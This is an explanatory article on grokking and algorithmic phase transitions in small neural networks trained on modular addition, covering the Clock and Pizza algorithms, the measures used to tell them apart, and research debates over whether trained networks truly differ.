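# Algorithmic phases and phase transitions in neural networks trained on arithmetic-like tasks

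## What is an algorithmic phase, and where is it studied?

An algorithmic phase is a range of training times or settings in which a neural network solves its task by the same internal procedure. An algorithmic phase transition is a sharp change from one procedure to another. Researchers study both mainly in very small networks trained on arithmetic, because they can examine the internals of such a network, write down the procedure it uses, and check that description against every possible input. The usual task is modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. For example, hours on a clock face add with p = 12, so 10 + 3 gives 1.

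Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small network on this task with p = 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. They used 30% of the sums, about 3,800, for training and kept the other 8,900 or so for testing. The network soon got every training sum right, but it failed on the unseen sums for thousands of epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Then, at around epoch 10,000, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. The same thing happened in all five runs from different random starting points. Researchers call it grokking when a network reaches high accuracy on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples.

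Training accuracy is 100% both well before and well after epoch 10,000, but the network must be computing its answers differently at the two times, because only one method works on new sums. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a small example with p = 5, where the training examples are 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A lookup table with these three entries gets them all right but has no answer for 2 + 4. A network that computes the rule also gets them all right, and gives 1 for 2 + 4. The lookup table is a memorising solution, meaning weights that give the right answers on the training examples but not on unseen ones. The rule is a generalising solution, which is right on both.

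Here a test on unseen sums is enough to tell the two apart, but such a test doesn't always work. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found pairs of networks that get every sum in the table right but compute the answer differently internally. No accuracy score can distinguish the networks in such a pair, and most of the methods in this field exist because of that problem.

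### The table of sums

The task can be pictured as a p-by-p table, where the cell in row a and column b holds the remainder when a + b is divided by p. The experimenter picks some cells at random for training and leaves the rest blank for the test. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), which made this set-up standard, compares the network's task to solving a Sudoku.

The network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols. Nothing in the input indicates that 7 comes after 6, or that 7 is a number at all, so any order that later appears inside the network must come from the pattern of the sums. The table is also finite, so test accuracy is measured on every remaining cell rather than a sample. As Zhao points out, the training and test cells come from the same table, so a failure on the test cells can't be explained by an unfamiliar kind of question.

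Grokking is dramatic only in a fairly narrow range of training-set sizes. Power and colleagues saw long delays before generalisation mainly when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalise at all in the time allowed. With more data, training and held-out accuracy rose more or less together. They measured the effect near the lower limit on a harder task related to modular addition, composing rearrangements of five objects. With 25–30% of the table in training, removing a further 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40–50%.

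### Inside the network

The network in the opening example is a one-layer transformer, a simplified version of the design used in today's language models. It receives three symbols (a, b and an equals sign) and processes them in four steps.

The embedding replaces each symbol with its own learned list of 128 numbers, a vector. Attention then carries information from a and b to the position of the equals sign by taking a weighted average, whose weights depend on which symbols are present. Four attention "heads" do this in parallel. A hidden layer of 512 units follows. Each unit adds up its inputs with learned weights and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule known as ReLU. An output layer turns the 512 results into 113 logits, one score for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest logit is the network's output. A circuit is the part of these weights and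 activations that carries out one computation.

Many studies use a simpler model, a two-layer network without attention that adds the embeddings of a and b, passes the sum through a hidden layer and outputs the logits. Zhong and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer and a close equivalent of this simpler network, a transformer whose attention weights are fixed at a constant. The comparison is informative because the algorithm a network learns depends on which operations it can perform easily. Attention can directly multiply one input-dependent quantity by another, while ReLU units can't do this directly but easily produce absolute values.

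Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is. The loss is computed by converting the logits into probabilities, then averaging the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability over the training sums. It can keep falling after accuracy reaches 100%, because the probability of a right answer can still rise, for example from 60% to 99.99%. Gradient descent adjusts the weights by repeatedly calculating which direction lowers the loss for each weight and moving the weight slightly that way.

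Most of these experiments add weight decay, a rule that steadily shrinks all weights. One update of a weight w then looks like this:

w → w − ηg − ηλw

Here g is the slope of the loss with respect to w (rescaled, in the optimiser that Nanda and colleagues used), η is the step size and λ is the strength of the decay. They used η = 0.001 and λ = 1, so the decay shrinks every weight by a thousandth at each step. If g were zero, a weight would halve in about 700 steps. Once the network fits all its training sums, the slopes become tiny but the decay continues, so the weights can keep changing for thousands of epochs while the training accuracy stays the same.

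Weight decay seems to accelerate grokking strongly without being required for it in every set-up, though the evidence conflicts a little. Nanda and colleagues found that their network did not grok without weight decay or a similar pressure towards simplicity. But the best-known run of Power and colleagues used no weight decay, and that network eventually generalised after close to a million steps. A main run of Nanda and colleagues, by comparison, lasted 40,000 steps.

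The seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as its starting weights. Two runs with identical settings but different seeds can reach different solutions, so a claim about which algorithm a setting produces needs evidence from many seeds.

### Numbers as points on a circle

When researchers open up networks that have learned modular addition, they often find the numbers arranged in circles. On such a circle the number a sits at the angle 2πka/p, which is the point

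(cos(2πka/p), sin(2πka/p)).

The whole number k is the frequency. With k = 1, the numbers run round the circle in order, as on a clock. Larger values of k spread consecutive numbers farther apart. One of the networks that Zhong and colleagues examined had p = 59 and a circle with k = 17, so adding 1 moves a number 17/59 of a full turn, about 104 degrees. The number 7 sits next to 0 on that circle because 7 × 17 = 119, which is two full turns of 59 places plus one place.

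The arrangement suits the task because it reduces numbers modulo p automatically. Adding p to a number increases its angle by exactly k full turns, which leads back to the same point. So a network that can compute the angle 2πk(a + b)/p from the points for a and b has the sum modulo p without dividing.

A circle takes up two dimensions, so a 128-dimensional embedding has room for many. For p = 113 there are 56 different frequencies, because k and p − k give mirror images of the same circle. The main network of Nanda and colleagues relied on five key frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Removing these five reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance. This is much better evidence that the network uses the circles than a picture of them would be, since a pattern can be visible in the weights without affecting the answer.

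Even if a network uses a circle, the circle doesn't show which algorithm the network runs, because two proposed algorithms, the Clock and the Pizza, start from the same circles. The Clock adds the angles of the two numbers, while the Pizza averages their two points and reads the answer from the midpoint's position.

### Three meanings of "algorithmic phase transition"

The word "phase" comes from physics, where ice and liquid water are phases of one substance. An order parameter is a quantity whose value indicates which phase a system is in. A phase diagram shows which phase occurs at each combination of conditions, such as temperature and pressure. For a network, the conditions might be the size of the training set and the strength of weight decay, and the order parameter might be the share of the embedding that lies on the key frequencies. Zhao advises choosing an order parameter other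 than the accuracy one wants to explain, because a jump in accuracy may only reflect how accuracy is scored. In physics, a transition becomes perfectly sharp in the limit of a very large system. A typical grokking experiment has no such limit built in, so "phase transition" is a working label in this field, and researchers have to argue case by case whether it applies in the physical sense.

The label has also been stretched over three kinds of comparison, which differ in what varies.

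In studies of training time, researchers compare one network's weights at different moments. In the run with p = 113, for example, the network relies on memorised sums early on and later uses a rule.

In studies of settings, researchers train many networks with different settings and compare them after training. Zhong and colleagues varied the width of the network and how much of its attention they left switched on. Networks with little attention mostly learned the Pizza algorithm, and those with more mostly learned the Clock, with a fairly clean boundary between the two. The boundary lies between separately trained networks, so no single network crosses it. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) gives an example outside arithmetic, in which separately trained transformers divide into two kinds of computation depending on the amount of training data and how often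 the data switches between codes.

In studies of the input, the network is finished, its weights are fixed, and only the question changes. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, report that Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, uses substantially different circuits for four-digit and eight-digit addition. They also supply a formal definition. For each task t, find the smallest circuit of the model m that accounts for its answers, written alg(m, t), and choose a measure ρ of the distance between circuits. A transition lies between tasks t and t′ if

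ρ(alg(m, t′), alg(m, t)) ≥ ε.

This definition is precise but weaker than the term "phase transition" suggests. The researcher chooses the threshold ε, and the two tasks need not be adjacent, so a gradual change between one-digit and eight-digit sums would count as a transition, as would a sudden switch.

Evidence for one of these kinds of change is not evidence for another. A sharp boundary between trained networks can exist even if each network formed gradually, and a network that changes abruptly during training may process all inputs the same way afterward.

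In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to continue random sequences and drew a single phase diagram over the number of training steps, the variety of the training data and the length of the input. They define algorithmic phases as ranges of experimental conditions in which a predefined algorithm explains the model's behaviour. Explaining behaviour is a weaker standard than identifying the internal procedure, because two procedures can agree on every output that anyone checks, as the Clock and the Pizza do in their final answers. Park and colleagues add some preliminary evidence from inside the network, but their phase diagram is based mainly on outputs.

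"Algorithmic transition" also has an unrelated sense. *When low-loss paths make a binary neuron trainable* (2026), for instance, uses it for the point where training a network becomes hard, regardless of what procedure the trained network would use.

### How the subject began

A team at OpenAI discovered grokking by accident. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), a team member went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run, and by the time the others looked, the network had become accurate on sums it had never seen. The team named the effect after "grok", a word the novelist Robert Heinlein coined for understanding something so thoroughly that the observer merges with it. Power, Burda and colleagues presented the effect in *Grokking* (2021) at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, and the better-known paper of the same title followed in January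 2022.

The 2022 paper's most famous graph shows division modulo 97, not addition. With half the table as training data, the network got nearly all its training examples right in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the rest of the table barely changed before step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step one million. The team tried a dozen operations, and most could be learned this way. The exception they pushed furthest was x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, which the network only memorised within the allotted steps, even with 95% of the table as training data. The paper also has plots in which the numbers of a modular-addition network form a ring. It doesn't explain what the network does with the ring, a question Nanda and colleagues took up a year later.

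In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking outside arithmetic, on tasks with images, language and molecules. They also eliminated it on the arithmetic-like tasks where it had first appeared. The delay in generalization therefore depends at least partly on how the network is trained.

The phrase "algorithmic phase transitions" originated separately, in work by Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022). *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* used it for transformers that fit a line to examples in their input, where the textbook method that best matched the predictions changed with the number of layers. Zhong and colleagues borrowed the phrase for modular addition in 2023 and narrowed it. They noted that earlier work on phase transitions in learning usually meant a sharp change in performance, whereas in their case performance is perfect on both sides of the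 boundary and only the internal computation differs. At the end of 2024, Sun and colleagues added a formal definition and applied the notion to changing inputs. They presented the notion as new, although the phrase was already two years old.

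## Which algorithms do networks find for modular addition?

Researchers have worked out two algorithms for modular addition in detail, the Clock and the Pizza. Both place each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The Clock then combines the points for two numbers by multiplication, and the Pizza by averaging. Averaging is easier for a network whose attention is fixed, but it fails on some sums, and trained networks contain extra parts that compensate for these failures. Many accurate networks fit neither description, and most of those remain unexplained.

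### The Clock

Nanda and colleagues described this algorithm in their network with p = 113, based on wave patterns in its weights and activations, and Zhong and colleagues gave it its name. It has three steps. First, the embedding turns the two numbers into points:

a → (cos wa, sin wa)

b → (cos wb, sin wb)

The network then needs the sum of the two angles. It can get this by multiplying coordinates, because of two standard trigonometric identities:

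cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb = cos(w(a + b))

cos wa sin wb + sin wa cos wb = sin(w(a + b))

The result is the point for a + b, so all pairs with the same sum modulo p end up in the same place. In the last step, the output layer holds a point (cos wc, sin wc) for each possible answer c. The logit of c is the dot product of that point with the point for a + b:

cos(w(a + b)) cos wc + sin(w(a + b)) sin wc = cos(w(a + b − c))

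This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

Zhong and colleagues use the example 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). With k = 1, each number is 30 degrees from the next, so 8 is at 240 degrees, at the point (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180 degrees, at (−1, 0). The first identity gives (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5, and the second gives (−0.5)(0) + (−0.87)(−1) = 0.87. The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60 degrees, the angle for 2. The logit for 2 is 1, and the logits for the neighbouring answers 1 and 3 are both cos 30° = 0.87.

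With more numbers on the circle, the neighbouring answers score much closer to the right one. At p = 59 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the answers next to it score 0.994, so a network with a single circle would need very large weights to give the right answer a high probability. Adding the logits from several circles solves this, because a wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. One of the networks of Zhong and colleagues relies on the frequencies 3, 17 and 44. With equal weights on these frequencies, the right answer scores 3 and the best wrong answer scores about 1.94.

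### The Pizza

The Pizza begins with the same two points but takes their average. The midpoint is

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

So the midpoint lies at half the angle of a + b, and its distance from the centre depends on how far apart a and b are. For 8 and 6, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), which is at 210 degrees and 0.87 from the centre. Doubling 210 degrees gives 420, a full turn plus 60 degrees, so the answer is again 2.

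Half the angle is ambiguous, though. The sum 1 + 1 also equals 2, but its midpoint lies at 30 degrees, opposite 210. The midpoints for any one answer all lie on a single line through the centre, on both sides of the centre. Cutting the disc into 2p slices therefore gives each answer two opposite slices, which gives the algorithm its name.

The network therefore needs an operation that doubles an angle and treats opposite points alike. Absolute values do both, thanks to the approximation

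|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

The two sides agree whenever t is a multiple of 45 degrees, and they differ by at most about 0.17 in between. If the midpoint is (x, y), the network can compute

|x| − |y| ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b))

(|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| sin(w(a + b)).

The second line is the same approximation applied after turning the axes by 45 degrees. Together they give the point for a + b, as in the Clock, but shrunk by a factor that depends on a − b. Reading out the answer as before gives the logit

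|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

For 8 + 6, the right answer, 2, gets |cos 30°| × 1, or about 0.87, compared with 1 in the Clock. These values assume a perfect doubling. With the absolute values as written, 2 gets 0.69, 3 gets 0.61 and 1 gets 0.58, so the network would still answer correctly, but by a smaller margin.

### How the hidden layer doubles an angle

Two ReLU units make one absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so eight hidden units are enough for the four absolute values that one circle requires. Trained networks use more units and get a smoother result. Zhong and colleagues analyzed one Pizza network without attention and found 44 hidden units used for a single circle. The combined output of these units followed the doubled angle closely. They showed this by feeding values through the units, which establishes that the doubling happens but doesn't explain why 44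 irregular-looking sets of weights produce it.

An explanation came in December 2024 from Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*. Their main example is a transformer with constant attention, p = 59 and 512 hidden units. Almost every unit in it responds mainly to one frequency. The unit's input is a wave in the half-angle w(a + b)/2, shifted by some wave offset φ, and its output weights form a wave over the possible answers c. The offset of the output wave is almost exactly 2φ. Leaving out the factor for the midpoint's distance from the centre, such a unit adds the following to the logit of c:

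ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ)

The unit is most active when the half-angle equals −φ, and it then gives the largest boost to the answer at the angle −2φ, which is exactly twice the half-angle. If the offsets of the units are spread evenly round the circle, adding up the units approximates an integral over φ from −π to π, and that integral has an exact value:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c))

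To see why, let θ = w(a + b)/2 + φ. The ReLU then keeps only values of θ between −90 and 90 degrees, and the second cosine becomes cos(2θ − w(a + b − c)). Expanding it gives cos 2θ cos(w(a + b − c)) plus a sine term, which cancels between positive and negative θ. This leaves cos(w(a + b − c)) times the integral of cos θ cos 2θ, which is 2/3.

Each hidden unit thus works like one rectangle in the school method for estimating the area under a curve. In the main example, the sum of the rectangles differs from the true integral by only 3–5% of the integral's typical size. Yip and colleagues also derived an upper bound on this error from the weights alone, without running the network on every pair of inputs. This bound is much looser, at 48–70% depending on the frequency, because it can't account for errors that cancel.

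When the analysis was repeated on 151 networks with different seeds, 100 had the same main frequency in the input and output of every unit. Of those 100, 78 also clearly showed the doubled offset at every key frequency, so the full pattern appears in about half of the networks. Many of the others come close, including 27 in which fewer than ten of the 512 units have mismatched frequencies.

### Why opposite pairs are a problem

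The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on a twelve-hour clock, so their midpoint is the centre. The factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| is then zero, so every answer gets a logit of zero. The same happens with 2 and 8 and with 3 and 9. These three pairs have different sums modulo 12 (8, 10 and 0) but the same midpoint, so no later step could recover the answer from that circle.

When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come very close. At p = 59, the factor falls to about 0.03 for the worst pairs, so the right answer scores only slightly higher than the wrong ones.

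Other frequencies help here too. On the circle with k = 17, two numbers that differ by 26 are almost opposite, and the factor is 0.03. For the same pair, the factor is 0.53 on the circle with k = 3 and 0.34 on the circle with k = 44, so those circles can supply the answer.

Zhong and colleagues tested how accuracy depends on the number of circles in Model A, a one-layer transformer with constant attention and p = 59. Their procedure, circle isolation, keeps two of the embedding's principal components (the directions along which it varies most), which contain one circle, and deletes the rest. With only its leading circle, Model A got 32.8% of all sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. Keeping the first three circles raised its overall accuracy to 91.4%. Model B, the same network with ordinary attention, scored 100% with three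 circles, and its accuracy didn't depend on a − b even with a single circle.

The rest of Model A's accuracy comes partly from a more specific repair. Each of its three main circles has a companion with twice the frequency, which Zhong and colleagues call an accompanying pizza. Numbers that are opposite on the main circle coincide on the companion. On a twelve-hour clock with k = 2, both 1 and 7 sit at 60 degrees. The midpoint on the companion already has the full angle w(a + b), so no doubling is necessary, and the network reads it out with a minus sign:

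−cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c))

For 1 + 7, the first cosine is −1, so the two minus signs cancel and the companion adds 1 to the right answer's logit, while the main circle adds 0. When a = b, the companion adds −1, so it needs a smaller weight than the main circle. With a weight of 0.3, for example, the right answer's combined logit is 0.3 for 1 + 7 and 0.7 for a number added to itself, instead of 0 and 1 from the main circle alone.

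Removing the companions from the fully trained Model A lowered its accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. They may matter more early in training. In a constant-attention network trained for just 600 epochs, removing a similar circle reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the companions form early to handle the opposite pairs and that weight decay then shrinks them as the main circles improve.

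Yip and colleagues found the same correction by a different route. The Clock formula fitted their network's logits better than the Pizza formula did (R² of 0.98, against 0.86), even though the network had constant attention and was expected to be a Pizza. They then split the ReLU into two halves, ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, and found that the logits from the absolute-value half fitted the Pizza formula better (R² of 0.99, against 0.85 for the Clock). The discrepancy came from weak second frequencies in the hidden units. In about 84% of units across their networks, the second frequency was twice the main one, and it contributes the same −cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)) term as a companion circle. This term raises the logits of opposite pairs and lowers those of close pairs, which makes a Pizza's output look more like a Clock's. A good fit to the Clock formula is therefore weak evidence that a network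 adds angles.

### Two measures for telling them apart

Inspecting circles by hand is too slow for hundreds of networks, so Zhong and colleagues defined two numbers that a program can compute. On both of them Model A comes out as a Pizza and Model B as a Clock. (One sentence of their paper has the two the wrong way round.)

The first is gradient symmetricity. For a pair of inputs a and b and a possible answer c, consider how the logit Q of c would respond to a small change in the embedding of a, written E_a, and to a small change in E_b. Each response is a gradient, a vector that points in the direction of fastest increase. Gradient symmetricity is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, averaged over a set of triples (a, b, c):

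s = average of sim(∂Q/∂E_a, ∂Q/∂E_b), where sim(u, v) = u·v/(|u||v|)

The Pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so changing either one has the same effect and s is 1. In the Clock, the effect of changing E_a depends on b. Differentiating the Clock's logit gives two gradients with a similarity of cos(w(a − b)), which averages to zero over all pairs. Measured on 100 random triples, s was 99.37% for Model A, almost exactly the value predicted for a Pizza. It was 33.36% for Model B, which is clearly not a Pizza but is also above the near-zero score of a perfect Clock.

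Distance irrelevance, the other measure, looks only at the logit of the right answer. Call this L. Group the pairs (a, b) by their difference d = a − b, find the standard deviation of L within each group, average these over the groups, and divide by the standard deviation of L over all pairs:

q = (average over d of std of L among pairs with difference d) / (std of L over all pairs)

In a network that implements the Pizza algorithm perfectly, L is the same for every pair with a given difference, so q is 0. If the difference explains none of the variation in L, q is close to 1. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B scored 0.85.

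For a perfect Clock, q is undefined, because the right answer always gets the same logit and both standard deviations are zero. In practice, q describes a Clock's imperfections. Zhong and colleagues found that the correct logits of Model B varied with a + b, which the Clock formula doesn't predict, and they suggest that the model's last step is imprecise once the circles are isolated. Because q is a ratio, it also doesn't reflect the size of the variation. A network with nearly constant correct logits would still score as a Pizza if the small remaining variation followed a − b.

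If the two measures disagree, Zhong and colleagues use distance irrelevance (q) to decide whether a network is a Pizza and gradient symmetricity to rule out a Clock. They give the typical range of q as 0 to 0.4 for a Pizza and 0.4 to 1 for a Clock, but they put the cut-off at 0.6 when drawing their map of settings.

They also compared the formulas with Model A's logits after isolating each of its three main circles. The Pizza formula explained 99.2–99.3% of the variance and the Clock formula 75.4–75.6%. The Clock figure doesn't suggest that Model A is partly a Clock, because the two formulas overlap a great deal. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) generated artificial logits from each formula and found that either one explained 81% of the variance of the other.

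Sager and colleagues used distance irrelevance to test whether the training rule changes the algorithm a network learns. They trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 31, with various optimisers and ways of assigning error to units. In their main check every network scored between 0.976 and 0.990, so none used the Pizza algorithm. The training rule did change how many units the computation used. Their networks receive a and b side by side, without adding the two embeddings first, and that alone may explain the high scores. When Zhong and colleagues trained simple networks without attention, those that added the embeddings often had low distance irrelevance, while those that received them side by side mostly had very high values. The logit patterns in the side-by-side networks resembled the Clock's without matching them, so a high score rules out the Pizza but doesn't show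 that a network uses the Clock.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later found less separation between the two kinds of transformer than Models A and B suggest. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they computed both measures on many trained networks, using all 59³ triples instead of a random hundred. Networks with constant attention and networks with learned attention overlapped substantially, and neither measure always distinguished them. They also used different training settings from the earlier work, including far weaker weight decay. They conclude that the two kinds of network run the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), which re-examined Model A, reaches the same conclusion.

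### A map of attention and width

To study networks in between Model A and Model B, Zhong and colleagues introduced a setting α, the attention rate. If M is the table of attention weights that a head computes and J is a table of ones, the network uses

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J.

At α = 0 the attention is constant, as in Model A, and at α = 1 it is ordinary attention, as in Model B. (Yip and colleagues describe the scale in reverse.)

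In one set of runs, Zhong and colleagues kept the width (the length of the embedding vectors) at 128 and drew α at random between 0 and 1. In another, they also varied the width from 32 to 512. The hidden layer has four times as many units as the width. Each network trained for 20,000 epochs on 80% of the 3,481 sums, and they discarded the runs that didn't reach 100% accuracy on the other 20%.

Networks become Pizzas at low attention rates and Clocks at high ones. The boundary between them is close to a straight line, and it moves to higher attention rates as the network gets wider. The proposed reason is that a wider network has longer vectors in its linear and ReLU layers, which the Pizza uses, while each attention weight, which the Clock needs, is still a single number.

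This explanation predicts that a wide enough network could become a Pizza even with ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues trained networks of width 1024 at α = 1 and got a Pizza, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. This took several tries, which suggests that such networks aren't typical at that width. The boundary seems robust to small design changes. It also appeared with a smoother alternative to ReLU, with separate embeddings for the first and second number, and with an equals sign added to the input.

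It is less clear how sharp the boundary is. Zhong and colleagues call the transitions "sharp" in their introduction, but later they refer to a continuous change and suggest that some networks near the boundary are hybrids, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas. They don't analyze any of these hybrids in detail. They drew the line on the map by fitting a statistical model to networks they had already sorted with fixed cut-offs, and such a fit produces a line whether the underlying change is abrupt or gradual.

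The map compares finished networks, so it can't show whether one network changes from a Pizza into a Clock during training. The closest evidence is a series of snapshots from a single run with ordinary attention. Early in that run, the correct logits showed a Pizza-like dependence on a − b, which gradually faded. Zhong and colleagues plotted this change but did not calculate gradient symmetricity or distance irrelevance for the snapshots, and the parts of the embedding they isolated may not yet have been circles. No published study appears to follow either measure through training. Doing so would take fairly little compute and could show whether Clocks regularly begin as Pizzas.

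### Networks without circles

The map also leaves out most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained, because it covers only those with circular embeddings. The team selected these networks using a measure they defined, called circularity. It takes the first four principal components of the embedding, finds the largest share of each that a single frequency can account for, and averages the four shares. A perfect set of waves scores 100%. The threshold for counting as circular was 99.5%, and Models A and B both scored about 99.8%.

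Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers passed. With two, three and four layers, 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08% passed. The threshold is strict, since one component at 97% would disqualify a network whose other three were perfect. Some of the rejected networks may therefore contain good circles along with something else. Others look entirely different. In one, the numbers lie along a line when suitably ordered, and in another they trace a looping curve in three dimensions. These networks also answer every sum correctly, but Zhong and colleagues left the study of their algorithms for later work.

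One non-circular arrangement, the regular grid, is better understood. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes a simplified transformer with constant attention and only two numbers per embedding, so the whole embedding can be plotted in two dimensions. During training, the embeddings sometimes formed circles and sometimes regular grids. Both arrangements place sums of embeddings close together when they have the same answer, which makes it easier for later layers to separate the answers. A grid can do this because equal steps along it add up in a regular way, much as equal angles do on a circle. That model's embedding is far smaller than the 128 dimensions of Models A and B, so it isn't known how many of the unexplained networks use grids.

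## Are the Clock and the Pizza really different algorithms?

The Clock and the Pizza are mathematically different procedures, because the Clock multiplies coordinates and the Pizza averages points, which gives different logits. Researchers disagree about whether trained networks divide into these two groups. The evidence against such a division is strong for the first layer, where networks with ordinary attention look much like networks with constant attention. It is weaker for the rest of the computation, where several measurements suggest that the two kinds of network differ at least in degree.

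### Cosets and remainders

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), describes both kinds of network as carrying out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem concerns cosets, which for addition modulo n are the sets of numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by a given factor of n. With n = 6 and the factor 3, the cosets are {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}.

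Suppose that n = 91, which is 7 × 13, and the sum is 40 + 61. Both numbers leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 7, so their sum leaves 3. When divided by 13, they leave 1 and 9, so their sum leaves 10. The answer is therefore in both the coset {3, 10, 17, ...} and the coset {10, 23, 36, ...}. According to the theorem, two such cosets have exactly one number in common if the factors share no divisor greater than 1. Here that number is 10, which equals 101 − 91.

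Most networks in this field work with a prime n, such as 59 or 113, which has no factors other than 1 and itself. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset as a run of neighbours on one of the network's circles. With n = 59 and frequency 17, neighbours differ by 7, so the numbers within two steps of 10 are 55, 3, 10, 17 and 24. With frequency 3, neighbours differ by 20, and the numbers within two steps of 10 are 29, 49, 10, 30 and 50. Only 10 appears in both sets. A network can therefore identify the exact answer by combining its approximate positions on a few circles.

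Real hidden units don't have such sharp edges. A cosine wave that peaks at 10 is positive for 29 of the 59 numbers, so a single unit barely narrows down the answer. The network has to add up graded contributions from many units.

McCracken and colleagues also calculate how many circles are enough. Suppose a network picks m frequencies at random and gives each answer c the sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over those frequencies as its logit. Then, with probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, as long as

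m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this requires four frequencies at n = 59 and eight at n = 5,900. The requirement grows with the logarithm of n, and the number of frequencies in trained networks also grew this way, with or without ordinary attention. A companion paper, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, reports nearly the same constants for Clock and Pizza transformers.

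This shows that both kinds of network combine a small number of waves, but it is unclear whether it shows more. The calculation uses the logits of an ideal Clock, without the Pizza's extra factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so the result doesn't cover the near-opposite pairs that the Pizza handles poorly. The paper's central theorem, that first-layer units are active only on approximate cosets, is also weaker than it sounds, because an approximate coset can have any length and, according to an appendix, every wave-shaped function satisfies the theorem.

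The substantive part of the argument is the evidence that hidden units are wave-shaped, and that evidence is good. When McCracken and colleagues replaced first-layer units with fitted waves, accuracy held up across a wide range of training settings. They also found that with n = 66, networks prefer frequencies that share a factor with 66 and so pick out exact cosets. But networks with a composite n often learned only one such frequency, along with others that share no factor with n, and one is too few for the exact theorem. This led the team to the approximate version.

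They call this an abstract algorithm and compare it to a graph search method, which programmers can implement with either a linked list or a queue. They also accept that "very different pizza or clock circuits" could compute the features, so this paper alone is compatible with two phases at a lower level of description.

### A disc or a torus

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, make the stronger claim that the two kinds of transformer also share the geometry of their internal activations. They start from what they call a simple neuron, a hidden unit whose input before the ReLU is

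cos(θa + φL) + cos(θb + φR).

Here θa and θb are the angles of the two numbers on the unit's circle, and φL and φR are wave offsets. The team groups the units by frequency. For each pair (a, b), the inputs to the units in a group are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Their theorem describes the shape that the points for all pairs form.

If the two offsets agree in every unit, a standard identity gives

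cos(θa + φ) + cos(θb + φ) = (cos θa + cos θb) cos φ − (sin θa + sin θb) sin φ.

Only the two brackets depend on a and b, so the points lie in a plane no matter how many units the group has. The brackets are the coordinates of the sum of the two circle points, which is twice the Pizza's midpoint, and the points fill a disc. If the offsets are independent, the inputs depend on four separate quantities: cos θa, sin θa, cos θb and sin θb. The points then lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one angle for each number. Adding the coordinates of a to those of b flattens the torus into the disc.

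If a Clock's attention had already added the angles, all pairs with the same sum would land on the same point, and these points would form a ring rather than either of those shapes.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined one group of units in each of two networks released by Zhong and colleagues, a Pizza and a Clock. In both, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc. The filled interior matters more than the percentage, because a ring also lies in a plane. The Clock's units also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, as one would expect from a Pizza. In a network that received the two embeddings side by side, the points instead formed a torus, and four components each explained about a quarter of the variation.

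Two released networks are a small sample, so the team trained many more. The main text gives the total as 703, but the appendix gives 703 for each of four designs. For every hidden unit, they recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most. In a simple neuron with equal offsets, that pair has a = b. The recorded pairs lay close to a = b in both kinds of transformer but were widely scattered in the side-by-side networks.

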